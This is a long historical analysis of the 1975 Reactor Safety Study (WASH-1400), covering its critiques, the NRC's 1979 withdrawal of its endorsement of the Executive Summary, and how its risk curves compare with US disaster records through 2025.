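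The team also applied the results for two plants to 98 others without increasing the uncertainty. Peach Bottom had an automatic system that stopped its recirculation pumps if the control rods failed to shut the reactor down. This made the calculated chance that a failed shutdown would melt the core 10 times lower. Many reactors had no such system in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978. Without it, Peach Bottom's calculated rate of core melts from failed shutdowns would rise from 12 to 120 per million reactor-years, and its total core-melt rate would be almost five times as high.

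### Fire, earthquakes and human error

The team had concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added little to the overall risk. Lewis's group was not convinced. Its main example was the fire at the Browns Ferry plant on March 22, 1975, which it called the most serious accident at a commercial light-water reactor in the United States.

Human error started the fire, which disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Some cables ran closer together than the rules allowed, so one fire could reach the wiring of both a system and its backup. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all 11 relief valves and could no longer keep the reactor at low pressure. Their only source of replacement water was a pump meant for another purpose, which was too small for long-term use. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down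 safely.

The group wrote that nobody reading the study would have identified fire as an important cause of accidents. The team added an estimate for fires of about one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years, starting from a 1 in 300 chance that a fire like the one at Browns Ferry would melt the core. Multiplying that chance by the frequency of such fires, one in roughly 300 reactor-years, gives about the team's estimate.

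The group criticised how the team had arrived at the 1 in 300. Seven relief valves had failed early in the fire and the other four after five and a half hours. The team treated the failure time of those four as random, with an average of five and a half hours, which gives a 63% chance that they would fail before then. But these four valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and they stopped working because frequent use had emptied it. The group compared this to a car that has travelled 250 miles on a full tank of fuel. The same formula would give the car about a one in seven chance of travelling 500 miles on the next tank.

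The group did not calculate its own probability, because too few of the events at Browns Ferry had been random. But the result is very sensitive to this probability. If the chance of a core melt from such a fire were 1 in 30, fires alone would cause one core melt every 10,000 reactor-years, twice the rate the study calculated for all other causes combined.

The earthquake calculation had more basic errors. The team assumed that at least two safety systems would have to fail, and used the geometric mean to estimate the chance that a given pair would fail. They forgot to account for the number of possible pairs, which is 45 for ten systems, for example. T. Hsieh and David Okrent of UCLA used different assumptions and found that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk.

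The group was less certain about human error, since none of its members specialised in the subject. The experts it consulted thought the team had done well with poor data. The group suspected that the team had overlooked some accidents that begin with a mistake, but had also underestimated how well operators would respond once an accident was under way. At Browns Ferry, for example, people started the fire but also saved the reactor.

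### Overestimates, praise and dissent

The Lewis group could not say whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, partly because the calculations gave little credit for improvisation like that of the operators at Browns Ferry. The study team had also often followed the regulators' habit of choosing cautious values when the data were uncertain. The team artificially raised the estimated risk further by moving 10% of each release category's probability into neighbouring categories. The group called that step "plain wrong" and remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

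The group considered event trees and fault trees a sound method but criticized how the team had used them. It called the study a substantial advance and the most complete picture of reactor accident probabilities then available. The team had shown that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors were important, and the group complained that the NRC had not changed its research and inspections enough in response. Such findings about relative importance are less vulnerable to error than absolute frequencies, because an error that affects every accident sequence equally does not change their order.

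The review's members disagreed about accidents that nobody had thought of. Some had "a nagging uncertainty" that something important would turn up. Others pointed out that American commercial plants had by then run for several hundred reactor-years, and that if the study had missed a major type of accident, early signs of it might have appeared. None had, with the possible exception of Browns Ferry. These members thought that overlooked accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten or more.

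Von Hippel disagreed in two footnotes. He doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish. After 300 reactor-years without a core melt, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 per reactor-year, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a fleet of 100 plants would have one core melt a year, compared with the study's estimate of one every 200 years.

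In a third footnote, von Hippel dissociated himself from the section that cleared Rasmussen's team of dishonesty. The Union of Concerned Scientists had accused the team of suppressing material on quality control at nuclear plants. Internal memos showed that the team had considered looking only for evidence that quality control was adequate. The other members strongly disapproved of this but noted that the memo writer had recommended a more honest approach. They found the accusation "without merit".

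### The industry's reply

EPRI had reviewed the 1974 draft, and in 1979 it compared the conclusions of its review with the Lewis group's. Erdmann and Kelly (1979) summarised the comparison in *Probabilistic Safety Analysis V*, a report for the institute. They agreed with most of the group's criticisms, including those of the geometric mean, the treatment of common-cause failures and the use of average plants, but disagreed with the group about whether the study's results were too high.

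EPRI's reviewers had listed 27 weaknesses in the draft and estimated the effect of each, partly by judgement. They divided the core-melt frequency by 2 because plants improve with experience, by 3 for operator actions, and by 2 for their treatment of pipe breaks and steam explosions. Together these changes lower the frequency by a factor of 12, to about one core melt in 240,000 reactor-years.

They also added uncertainty factors of 3, for evacuation and for applying the results to 100 plants, and 10, for inconsistencies in the analysis. Uncertainty factors from independent sources combine as follows:

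Total factor = exp √((ln 5)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 10)²) ≈ 20

EPRI's uncertainty factor was four times the one that Lewis's group had called too small, so the industry's reply supports the group's view that the study's range was too narrow. But EPRI also lowered the central estimate so much that the top of its range, about 1 in 12,000 per reactor-year, is below the study's upper limit of 3 in 10,000.

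This result depends on the factor of 12, and half of that comes from EPRI's judgements about operators and plant improvements. Lewis's group agreed that operators could prevent accidents, but thought nobody could quantify the effect. Most of the original staff of EPRI's project had also worked on the Reactor Safety Study, so EPRI's review was not entirely independent.

EPRI also argued from operating experience. Erdmann and Kelly tentatively concluded that even if the study's core-melt estimate was too low, it was too low by a factor of less than 4. The abstract of EPRI's full comparison drops the word "tentative" and states that the report "demonstrates" that the results cannot be significantly optimistic.

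The tentative wording is more justified. A rate four times the study's would be one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years, and ruling that out with 95% confidence would require about 15,000 reactor-years without a core melt. Commercial plants had accumulated only a small fraction of that. EPRI's argument relied on the number of reactors expected to operate during the rest of the century, so it depended on experience that did not yet exist.

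### A second look at Surry and Peach Bottom

About 15 years after the original study, the NRC analysed the same two plants again, along with three others, in NUREG-1150. Rasmussen reportedly took the result as support for his work. According to an article on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, he said the two studies' core-melt estimates agreed closely. This account of his remarks is second-hand, but the claim can be checked.

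The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perspectives and Uses*, a part of the new study, reports lower median frequencies for both plants. The old and new ranges still overlap considerably, but the difference is greater for Peach Bottom than for Surry, so "close agreement" is fair for Surry but generous for Peach Bottom.

For the five plants, the 95th percentile is 10 to 100 times the 5th. An uncertainty factor of 5 in either direction gives a ratio of 25, which is within that span. This is some evidence that the original range for core melts was not greatly understated. But the new ranges are for individual plants, not a whole fleet, and they exclude fires and earthquakes, which the NRC analysed separately. They also cover only core damage, not the deaths that might follow.

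The totals for Surry are similar, but the causes of the accidents differ greatly. The new analysts included leaks from the seals of the reactor coolant pumps, which Rasmussen's team had not identified. This raised the estimated frequency of small leaks at Surry tenfold. Meanwhile, the plant's owners had connected several safety systems of its two reactors so that one could back up the other, which more than offset the increase. The agreement with the 1975 estimate is partly a coincidence, because the new estimate is for a modified plant and includes accidents missing from the old estimate.

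The new study also supports the group's view that the original had underestimated operators' ability to rescue a failing plant. Rasmussen's team had considered only the recovery of electric power, and including other operator actions lowered the estimates. Even so, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised caution about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the analysts might have left some events out.

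### What wider bounds do to the comparison

Lewis's group gave no replacement for the factor of 5, so the table below can only illustrate the effect of a larger error. It shows reactor accidents with 1,000 or more early deaths at 100 times the frequency the study estimated. Nobody in the group proposed the factor of 100.

| Event with 1,000 or more deaths | Times as frequent as reactor accidents, 1975 | If reactor accidents are 100 times as frequent |
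|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 40,000 | 400 |
| Earthquake | 20,000 | 200 |
| Explosion | 8,000 | 80 |
| Fire | 5,000 | 50 |
| Toxic gas | 1,000 | 10 |
| Airplane crash | 500 | 5 |
| Meteorite impact | 1 | 1/100 |

Hurricanes would still be far more frequent than reactor accidents, even if the count of hurricanes was misleading. Two hurricanes of this size are on record, and the lower statistical limit on their frequency is about a sixth of the observed rate. Using that limit together with the hundredfold error still leaves hurricanes about 50 times as frequent as reactor accidents. The gap between air crashes and reactor accidents is much less certain. If the modelled frequency of aircraft hitting crowds were ten times too high, reactor accidents would be twice as frequent as air crashes.

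If the study's estimate of reactor accident frequency were wrong by a factor of 100, accidents could be 100 times as frequent as meteorite impacts or 100 times rarer. Even the factor of 5 uncertainty that the study gave was too wide to support a claim that the two frequencies were equal.

An error of a factor of 100 could hardly come from the core-melt estimate alone. That would mean one core melt in 200 reactor-years, and the chance of seeing none in the 659 reactor-years that the NRC staff counted would be only about 4%. Part of the error would have to come from the study's estimate that only one core melt in 5,000 would cause that many early deaths, which no operating record could test.

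Wider bounds also raise the expected number of accidents, even if the median stays the same. The study gave the median of each distribution, the value that the true frequency is equally likely to lie above or below. In a log-normal distribution, the mean is higher than the median, and the gap grows with the uncertainty. With a factor of 5, the mean is 1.6 times the median. With EPRI's factor of 20 it is about 5 times the median, and with a factor of 100 about 50 times.

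Errors in the accident frequencies also multiply the effect of leaving out latent cancer deaths. Counting those deaths raises the estimated frequency of reactor accidents that kill 1,000 or more people by a factor of at least 100. If the accident frequencies were also 100 times too low, the two corrections together would raise the estimate by a factor of at least 10,000. Hurricanes that deadly would then be at most four times as frequent as such reactor accidents, and earthquakes at most twice as frequent.

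## How the summary was written, used and disowned

Officials had been quoting the study's comparisons for four years when the Lewis group reported in September 1978. The comparisons were in the draft that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) sent out for comment on August 20, 1974. The agency's own regulatory staff was among the reviewers.

### Early warnings inside the Atomic Energy Commission

A task force of the regulatory staff finished its review of the draft in November 1974, and the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) sent it to Rasmussen on December 2. The task force agreed that nuclear risks were very low and smaller than most other risks people face. It called the comparison "a useful yardstick to calibrate the reader's understanding", but added that people could interpret such comparisons in different ways, so the draft's version was "not necessarily the final judgment on the matter".

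Some of the task force's detailed comments were more damaging. The draft gave an uncertainty range for its final results without any calculation to support it. It used medians for the accident probabilities, and the task force thought means would have been about twice as high. It multiplied the results for two plants by 100 without enough information to tell whether those plants were typical. The task force listed several features that were not typical, including the piping behind the two-valve accident at Surry. It also wanted the individual risk figures to reflect how close a person lives to a reactor or a dam.

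The task force believed that core melts would be substantially rarer than the draft estimated. It had also raised concerns about the uncertainty range and the scaling to 100 plants. The Lewis group raised both issues again four years later, so the final report had evidently not settled either.

Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who had met Rasmussen to plan the study, had broader doubts, which predated the draft and concerned the method, not the comparisons. According to Wellock, Hanauer thought no one could yet be sure that probability analysis covered every way a reactor might fail, or that its models matched real accidents. He also thought there were too few data on failures. When General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down at less than one in 400 trillion, he called the estimate "nonsense". Rasmussen himself warned in 1972 of "a significant lack of precision in our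 final result".

These doubts matter for the comparisons because an analyst can rank a reactor's weak points without knowing its true accident frequency, but needs that frequency to compare the reactor's risk with a dam's.

### How the comparisons got into the study

James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who strongly supported nuclear power, gave the comparisons a section of their own. In a note that Wellock quotes, the staff explained that "the public daily accepts risks to its health and safety" when it uses cars, aircraft, subways and elevators. The section would compare reactor risks with these familiar ones. It later became the Executive Summary.

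The note nearly argues that people who accept flying should also accept reactors. Ramey left the AEC in mid-1973, when Rasmussen had done little of the fault-tree work, so the AEC planned the comparison before it had results to include.

AEC leaders hoped for reassuring results. The general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, thought the study would "bury WASH-740", the 1957 report that had estimated 3,400 deaths from a severe accident. Ramey was more nervous. Early in 1973 he said of the plan to estimate consequences, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He agreed to the plan that May, after Rasmussen gave the commissioners rough figures. Rasmussen put the chance of a core melt with serious health effects at one in a million, and the worst case at 1,400 early deaths once in 10 billion years.

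Wellock describes that estimate as based more on judgement than on method. The draft then put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000, far higher than the commissioners had expected. The commissioners' hopes therefore explain why the study has a section of favourable comparisons, but they are not evidence that anyone adjusted the calculations to suit those hopes.

### Officials, industry and Congress

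Rasmussen began promoting the study before it had results. In September 1973 he told the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that he expected it to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. Congressman Craig Hosmer called it "one of the most significant things" the committee had heard about reactor safety in years. The AEC also began saying in its environmental reviews of new plants that the study would address the probability of the most severe accidents. When the draft came out in August 1974, the trade magazine *Nuclear Industry* ran an article with "Reassuring Rasmussen Report" in its title.

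That year Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's chairman, presented the first estimates to Congress. According to Bartel, she likened the odds of a major accident to those of getting four of a kind twice in draw poker. Some people objected that the odds of poker hands are far more certain than the study's accident estimates.

The comparison is also vaguer than it sounds. The chance of being dealt four of a kind in five cards is 1 in 4,165, so the chance of two such hands in a row is about 1 in 17 million. Exchanging cards, as draw poker allows, makes one such hand roughly ten times as likely and two in a row roughly 100 times as likely. The odds of a "major accident" depend even more on what the term means. The draft put the yearly chance for one reactor at 1 in 17,000 for a core melt and 1 in 100 million for an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths.

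The NRC announced the final report on October 30, 1975. Its press release, quoted in a later policy statement (Hendrie 1979), described nuclear plants as "about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents" than other human activities. The Executive Summary had made this claim only about accidents that kill large numbers of people. For fatal accidents of any size, the ratio would be in the millions, because cars alone killed more than 55,000 Americans in 1969 and the study expected a core melt, fatal or not, only once in 200 years. The release thus changed the meaning of the comparison and made nuclear power look worse than the study's own figures did. It also quoted the NRC's chairman calling the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

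Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had little time to check that work. In the NRC's *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978), an unofficial transcript of a commissioners' meeting, Darrel Eisenhut, one of the reviewers, says that about five people had two weeks to look at parts of the final report as it was going to press. They did not have the Executive Summary, which was the part most readers would see, or the details of the model of accident consequences. Even so, they concluded in a draft dated October 28 that the study had met its aim of a realistic assessment "as reasonably as possible". The NRC publicly praised the report two days later.

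Commissioner Victor Gilinsky attributed the schedule to Congress, which was considering whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act. The act limits how much the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Gilinsky recalled a deadline of about November 3. The NRC's letters were inconsistent about whether the study had anything to do with the act. In 1976 NRC staff testified in a court case about whether the act was constitutional. The lower court rejected their position and the Supreme Court upheld it, but a staff member told the commissioners that the Supreme Court had not relied only on the study's estimates.

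The comparisons also became a standard answer to worried citizens. In 1978 the NRC staff searched the agency's correspondence for uses of the study. Del Bunch, who presented the results, said the most common statement was that the risks of reactor accidents were low compared with those of meteorites, airplane crashes and other hazards. If the letters used those words, they went further than the Executive Summary, which gives reactors and meteorites the same frequencies. A few letters said that the study confirmed the commission's conviction that plants meeting its regulations were safe. One described the summary as a "fair and accurate explanation" of the full study for laypeople.

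Opponents mainly attacked the impression of certainty the report gave. In March 1977 Congressman Morris Udall asked the NRC for a new summary, citing a "widespread belief" that the report's presentation had "created a misleading impression of the certainty and comprehensiveness of its conclusions". By late 1978 the Union of Concerned Scientists was calling the study discredited and arguing that the NRC had to reconsider its rules because its belief in the safety of reactors depended on the study. The NRC staff replied that the study had played only a supplementary part in licensing decisions.

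### The Lewis group's verdict on the presentation

Lewis and colleagues wrote that an executive summary normally gives the main findings to a decision-maker who has no time to read the report. Rasmussen's team had instead written theirs for the public, in "a generally soothing tone". The summary was by far the most widely read part of the study among the public and policymakers, so its omissions mattered more than those of a technical appendix.

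The group also objected to the choice of hazards, because motor vehicles, air travel and hurricanes each have "an entirely different risk and benefit profile" from nuclear power. Drivers accept the risk of a crash in return for the journey, while a hurricane has no such benefit. A country cannot choose whether to have hurricanes, so knowing that reactors kill fewer people than hurricanes does not help it decide whether to build reactors.

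In a section on how people perceive risk, the group quoted an old argument about small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 ignores that chance of dying within a day. The historian Edward Gibbon asked whether the same man would feel easy if a lottery were held to choose an immediate victim and his name were on one of the 10,000 tickets. It may be reasonable to react differently to the two risks even though their probability is the same.

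Lewis and his colleagues concluded that the summary and two chapters of the main report presented the results in a way that suggested the risks were acceptable. They considered acceptability a separate question, which also depended on radioactive waste, the spread of nuclear weapons, and economic and environmental effects. The suggestion also damaged the technical review of the draft, because the few people outside the project who were qualified to check the calculations spent some of their effort on arguments about whether society should accept nuclear power.

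The group called it "unfortunate" that the NRC had issued the summary as part of the report. It thought a separate document comparing nuclear risks with others would have been "more proper", but conceded that this was open to argument. According to Hendrie, Lewis told the commissioners that the text was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, not a summary of the report.

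The study team had written that it was not judging whether the risks were acceptable and was leaving that decision to society. This disclaimer is clear, and the Lewis group did not accuse the team of openly declaring the risks acceptable. But the disclaimer only partly answers the criticism, because reactors rank at or near the bottom in three graphs, and the section was originally meant to set reactor risks beside risks that people already accepted.

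Bunch offered another defence in 1978, saying that the summary was meant to inform the public and so did not have to contain the details of the study. That is a good reason to leave out failure rates and fault trees, but not to leave delayed cancers out of the graphs, because by the study's own estimate they made up more than 99% of the expected deaths.

### The commissioners' meeting of December 1978

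On December 14, 1978, the commissioners discussed an eight-page statement the staff had drafted in response to the Lewis review. The statement agreed with the review in general and proposed that copies of the study be sent out with the review's findings. When Commissioner John Ahearne asked what it said about the Executive Summary itself, Bunch replied, "It says nothing, sir," according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript.

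Bunch said the staff had criticised the way the NRC had described the summary, not the summary itself. He said the study group, not the AEC or the NRC, had written it. Ahearne asked whether he was sure that none of its authors had worked for either agency, and Bunch acknowledged that some had been on loan from the agency. The distinction was also weak because the AEC had commissioned the study, one of its commissioners had added the section that became the summary, and the NRC had published it.

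The commissioners also disagreed about how much of the rest of the study was still valid. Lewis had told them he was losing confidence even in its ranking of accidents. If the estimate for one type of accident could be wrong by a factor of 100, he could not see how to judge its importance relative to another. He added that he could not tell from the study whether a reactor was safe. Herbert Kouts, another member of the review group, was not sure he fully agreed.

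The written review was more favourable to the rankings than Lewis's personal remarks, and it criticised the NRC for making too little use of them. Bunch pointed out that this criticism made sense only if the numbers had some validity. One NRC office wanted the staff to stop using the estimates until someone had rechecked them, but Bunch's draft allowed cautious use. Joseph Hendrie, by then the NRC's chairman, refused to let Lewis's remarks outweigh a text that all seven members of the review group had negotiated.

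### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

The commission issued its policy statement on January 18, 1979, and this time it dealt with the summary directly. The statement and the staff instructions that Hendrie sent to Congress with it treat the parts of the study differently:

| Part of the study | The NRC's position in January 1979 |
|---|---|
| Executive Summary | Withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" |
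| Overall estimate of accident risk | Did "not regard as reliable" |
| Review of the draft by outside experts | Called it inadequate and promised better reviews in future |
| Probabilities of individual events | Allowed for comparing designs or rules, but not as the main basis for a decision |
| Model of accident consequences | Barred as a basis for licensing particular sites until improved and tested |
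| Individual parts of the analysis | Expected staff to use them where data and methods were good enough |
| Probabilistic risk assessment in general | Supported wider use |

The NRC did not withdraw the study or stop distributing the summary. It told its staff to send the Lewis review and the new statement to everyone known to have received the study, and to enclose both with any future copy. They also had to review past letters, licensing decisions and public statements that had relied on the study, and correct them where necessary.

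Staff members who compared the study's overall curves or tables with other risks now had to indicate the wide range of uncertainty. They also had to mention how hard it is to have much confidence in estimates far below the rates that experience can confirm. This was essentially Frank von Hippel's objection, which had appeared only in a footnote in the Lewis review.

The rule addressed the graphs' false precision, but it did not require staff to disclose the other main fault, which was that the curves counted only early deaths. Staff could therefore follow the rule, give a wide uncertainty range in a letter, and still leave out nearly all the deaths predicted in the study.

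The newspapers emphasised the withdrawal. Bartel quotes the January 20 headline in *The New York Times*, "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study", and notes that *The Washington Post* reported in its headline that the NRC had called the report unreliable. Both headlines were fair about the summary and the overall risk estimate, but omitted that the commission also wanted more of this kind of analysis. Ten weeks later, the accident at Three Mile Island gave the study's findings about small leaks and human error new importance.

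### The 1981 comparison

In February 1981 the NRC published *A Risk Comparison* by Coppola and Hall, the kind of separate document the Lewis group had preferred. It came from Brookhaven, the laboratory behind the 1957 estimate the AEC had hoped to bury. The paper's immediate purpose was to provide background for work on risk criteria, which would help regulators decide how much risk to allow.

The two authors made several changes that answered earlier complaints. They used dashed lines for estimates and labelled the reactor curve in their main graph "early fatalities only", the correction Rasmussen's team had failed to make. They left out meteorites and added floods, shipping, railways, mining, road accidents and the transport of liquefied gas. They also left out property damage, because the available estimates were too rough.

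They warned readers not to judge a hazard's total risk from graphs of disasters. In the United States, events that killed ten or more people caused fewer than 1,000 deaths a year, while accidents of all kinds caused about 100,000. Of the roughly 52,000 people who died on the roads in an average year, 18 died in crashes that killed ten or more. The original graphs had therefore left out almost all road deaths, although the study's table of individual risks had included them.

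The most useful addition was a comparison of ways to generate electricity. It largely avoids the Lewis group's objection about different benefits, because coal and nuclear plants of the same size both supply the same product. Coppola and Hall cited estimates of 15 to 120 deaths a year for a large coal plant and 0.7 to 1.6 for a nuclear plant. The coal estimates include delayed deaths from air pollution, while the nuclear estimates consist mostly of deaths from accidents in mining, industry and transport, and exclude core melts.

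Adding core melts would not change the order. The Reactor Safety Study's average of about two latent cancer deaths a year for 100 plants is 0.02 per plant. Even if that were 100 times too low, the nuclear total would be less than 4 deaths a year per plant. New air-quality rules had cut the estimates for coal by more than half, which narrows the gap but probably does not close it. The coal estimates left out pollution disasters such as the London fog of December 1952, to which some sources attribute 4,000 to 8,000 deaths. This comparison therefore depends much less on the disputed accident probabilities than the original graphs did.

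Coppola and Hall were less successful with long-term effects. They gave latent cancer deaths a separate curve and wrote that readers would have to combine early and latent deaths before comparing reactors with hazards that kill at once. One method they described weights each death according to the years of life lost. But their main graph still compared other disasters with early reactor deaths alone. Readers who looked only at that graph would again miss most of the expected deaths, although its label now indicated that the graph was incomplete.

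They included a table of confidence factors and warned that predicted curves for rare disasters have large uncertainties. But they took the reactor curves for both early and latent deaths from the Reactor Safety Study without recalculating the risk. Two years earlier, the NRC had said that it did not consider the study's overall risk estimate reliable.

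## How the curves fared in the fifty years that followed

The table below tests the study's curves against the American record of disasters from October 1975 through 2025. The predicted numbers are the Executive Summary's frequencies multiplied by 50 years. The summary gives no frequency for dam failures, so the dam row uses the rate from the study's own list, five in 84 years. The core-melt row uses reactor-years instead of calendar years.

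| Event in the United States | Expected at the study's rate | Observed | What the difference can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air crash, 100+ deaths | 25 | 10, none after 2001 | The rate fell sharply |
| Tornadoes, 100+ deaths in a day | 10 | 2 | The rate probably fell |
| Hurricane, 100+ deaths | 10 | 2 to at least 6 | Depends on which deaths count |
| Hurricane, 1,000+ deaths | 2 | 0 to 2 | Fits the curve on any count |
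| Fire, 100+ deaths | 7 | 3 | Improvement or luck |
| Accidental explosion, 100+ deaths | 3 | 0 | Improvement or luck |
| Dam failure, 100+ deaths | 3 | 0 | Improvement or luck |
| Earthquake, 100+ deaths | 2.5 | 0 | Very little |
| Earthquake, 1,000+ deaths | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Toxic gas, 100+ deaths | 0.5 | 0 | Nothing |
| Core melt | 0.25 | 1, partial | Very little |
| Reactor accident, 10+ early deaths | 0.002 | 0 | Nothing |

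The non-nuclear rows for 100 or more deaths add up to about 61 expected disasters. The United States had between 17 and 21, about a third as many, although its population grew by more than half. The curves were too high as forecasts, mainly because the study assumed that past rates would continue. This error matters little to the claimed ratio of 10,000, which would fall to about 3,000 if the reactor frequencies were right.

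### Hurricanes and how their deaths were counted

Katrina in 2005 and Maria in 2017 are the only hurricanes since 1975 that may have killed 1,000 or more Americans. Katrina's toll was long given as 1,833, as in Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018). The National Hurricane Center later lowered it in *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina*, as revised by Knabb, Rhome and Brown (2023). WGNO's *Hurricane Katrina death toll lower, damage estimate higher, new federal report says* gives the new total as 1,392, based mainly on medical logs of more than 1,000 victims.

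Audacy's *Hurricane Katrina less deadly than thought* divides Katrina's death toll into 520 direct deaths, 565 indirect deaths and 307 of indeterminate cause. Direct deaths result from the storm's own forces, such as drowning in the surge. Indirect deaths include those from a loss of power or medical care. Katrina's toll therefore exceeds 1,000 only if indirect deaths are counted. The exact number is still disputed because of incomplete reporting and discrepancies in medical records, according to FOX Weather's *Remembering Hurricane Katrina, 21 years after one of America’s worst natural disasters*.

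The method of counting made an even larger difference for Maria. Puerto Rico's official toll was 64 until August 2018, when the governor raised it to 2,975. Many death certificates had not recorded the storm's role because doctors lacked clear guidelines, according to Science News' *Officials raise Puerto Rico’s death toll from Hurricane Maria to nearly 3,000*. Researchers at George Washington University estimated how many more people died from September 2017 through February 2018 than would have died without the storm. They adjusted for emigration because the island lost about 280,000 of its 3.3 million inhabitants in five months, and a smaller population has fewer deaths. Their 95% range was 2,658 to 3,290, according to the summary reprinted by Latino Rebels. A Harvard study had estimated more than 4,600 deaths, a difference the George Washington team attributed to Harvard's treatment of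 household size, according to GW Today's *GW Researchers*.

Maria might not have qualified for Rasmussen's list. The list gives 1,836 deaths for the 1928 hurricane, which is the toll in Florida and excludes about 300 people killed in Puerto Rico. The number of hurricanes with 1,000 or more deaths is therefore zero if only direct deaths on the mainland count, one if indirect deaths are included, and two if Puerto Rico is included as well. With two expected, the chance of seeing none is 14%, so even the lowest count is compatible with the curve.

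Hurricanes with 100 or more deaths are a better test because the study's predicted rate implies ten in fifty years. Only Katrina, in 2005, and Helene, in 2024, caused that many direct deaths on the mainland. If the predicted rate were right, the chance of two or fewer would be about 0.3%. Including indirect deaths and Puerto Rico adds at least Maria, Harvey, Sandy and Ian. Better warnings have probably helped reduce direct deaths, but they do less to prevent deaths during the months without electricity that may follow a storm.

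Tornadoes show a similar fall. The study counted all of a day's tornadoes as one event, such as those of April 11, 1965, which killed 271 people. Only two days since 1975 have had 100 or more tornado deaths, both in 2011: April 27, during an outbreak, and May 22, when a tornado hit Joplin.

### Air crashes and deliberate attacks

At 100 deaths, the air-crash curve was based on one of the best historical records, but it became badly outdated within a generation. From the San Diego collision in 1978 to the crash of American Airlines Flight 587 in New York in November 2001, the United States had ten accidental crashes with 100 or more deaths, compared with about 13 expected from the study's rate. It then had none through 2025, although the same rate implied another 12. If the rate had not changed, the chance of such a gap would be less than 1 in 100,000. The worst accident in that period, a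 collision above the Potomac River in January 2025, killed 67 people. Americans also fly far more than in 1975, so the risk per flight fell even further than the number of crashes.

The study estimated that an aircraft would kill 1,000 or more people once in 2,000 years, based on a model of aircraft falling on crowds by accident. On September 11, 2001, hijackers killed 2,977 people with four airliners, and about 2,700 of the victims were on the ground. The estimate was low mostly because a falling aircraft is unlikely to hit a crowd by chance, which does not apply when a pilot aims at a crowded building.

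The attacks therefore show that the curve labelled "air crashes" left out some of the ways in which aircraft kill people, not that the accident model was wrong. The curve for explosions had the same gap. No accidental explosion in the United States has killed 100 people since 1975, but the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 in 1995.

The reactor analysis also covered only accidental aircraft crashes, so it excluded an attack like that of September 11. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report put the chance of a damaging crash at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million a year for some plants within five miles of an airport, and lower for most others. In 2009 the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner crash.

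### Dam failures and chlorine releases

No American dam failure has killed 100 people since 1975. The deadliest failures were both in 1977, when the Laurel Run dam in Pennsylvania killed about 40 people and the Kelly Barnes dam in Georgia killed 39. The much larger Teton Dam in Idaho killed 11 when it failed in 1976, in daylight and after some warning. With three failures of at least 100 deaths expected, there is a 5% chance of seeing none, so their absence is weak evidence of improvement.

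The result also depends on what counts as a dam. The study's list of dam failures included a levee failure at Yuba City in 1955. By that rule, the dam curve should also include the levee and floodwall failures that drowned hundreds of people in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina.

The worst dam disaster on record happened in August 1975, two months before the final report came out, when a typhoon caused Banqiao Dam and dozens of others in China's Henan province to fail. The floods drowned about 26,000 people, and some estimates that include later famine and disease reach 171,000 or more. The Chinese government kept the disaster secret for years, so Rasmussen's team could not have used it.

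Banqiao supports the study's assumption that a dam failure could kill 10,000 people or more, which American records could not confirm. It doesn't support the estimate that the United States would have one such failure in 1,000 years, because China had different dams, warnings and populations downstream. Banqiao also shows that floods can cause more delayed deaths than immediate ones, at least where food supplies and medical care break down. In the higher estimates, about five people died later for each one who drowned. The study's ratio of delayed to immediate deaths for severe reactor accidents was much higher, at 26 to one.

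Chlorine accidents have been less deadly than the graphs might suggest. A tank car rupture killed eight people at Youngstown, Florida, in 1978, and another killed nine at Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005. Both tolls are just below ten deaths, where the graphs begin. Two accidents are too few to test the model's prediction of one accident with 100 deaths every 100 years.

### One partial melt at Three Mile Island

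On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which was in effect a small leak. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

American power reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years. At one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number is:

5,000 × 1/20,000 = 0.25

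The country had one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years. If the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was right, the chance of at least one melt was 22%, so the accident was not very surprising. Applied to that one event, the study's own formula for small counts gives a range from 1 in 1,050 to 1 in 97,000 per reactor-year, and the estimate is well within it.

The accident counts more heavily against the estimate if the calculation stops in 1979, when American plants had run for only about 500 reactor-years and the expected number of melts was 0.025. But ending the calculation at an accident exaggerates the accident rate. The full record also rules out much higher rates. After 300 reactor-years, von Hippel could not exclude a rate of one melt per 100 reactor-years, which would by now have produced about 50 melts.

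Three Mile Island may not count as a core melt in the study's sense, because the study's core melts involved molten fuel escaping from the reactor vessel, and at Three Mile Island the vessel held. A strict count of core melts would therefore be zero.

The Three Mile Island accident caused no early radiation deaths, and *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, states that there were no adverse health effects. This fits the study's prediction that the "most likely" core melt would cause fewer than one death and less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. Insurers paid tens of millions of dollars in claims, however, so the prediction was better for deaths than for money.

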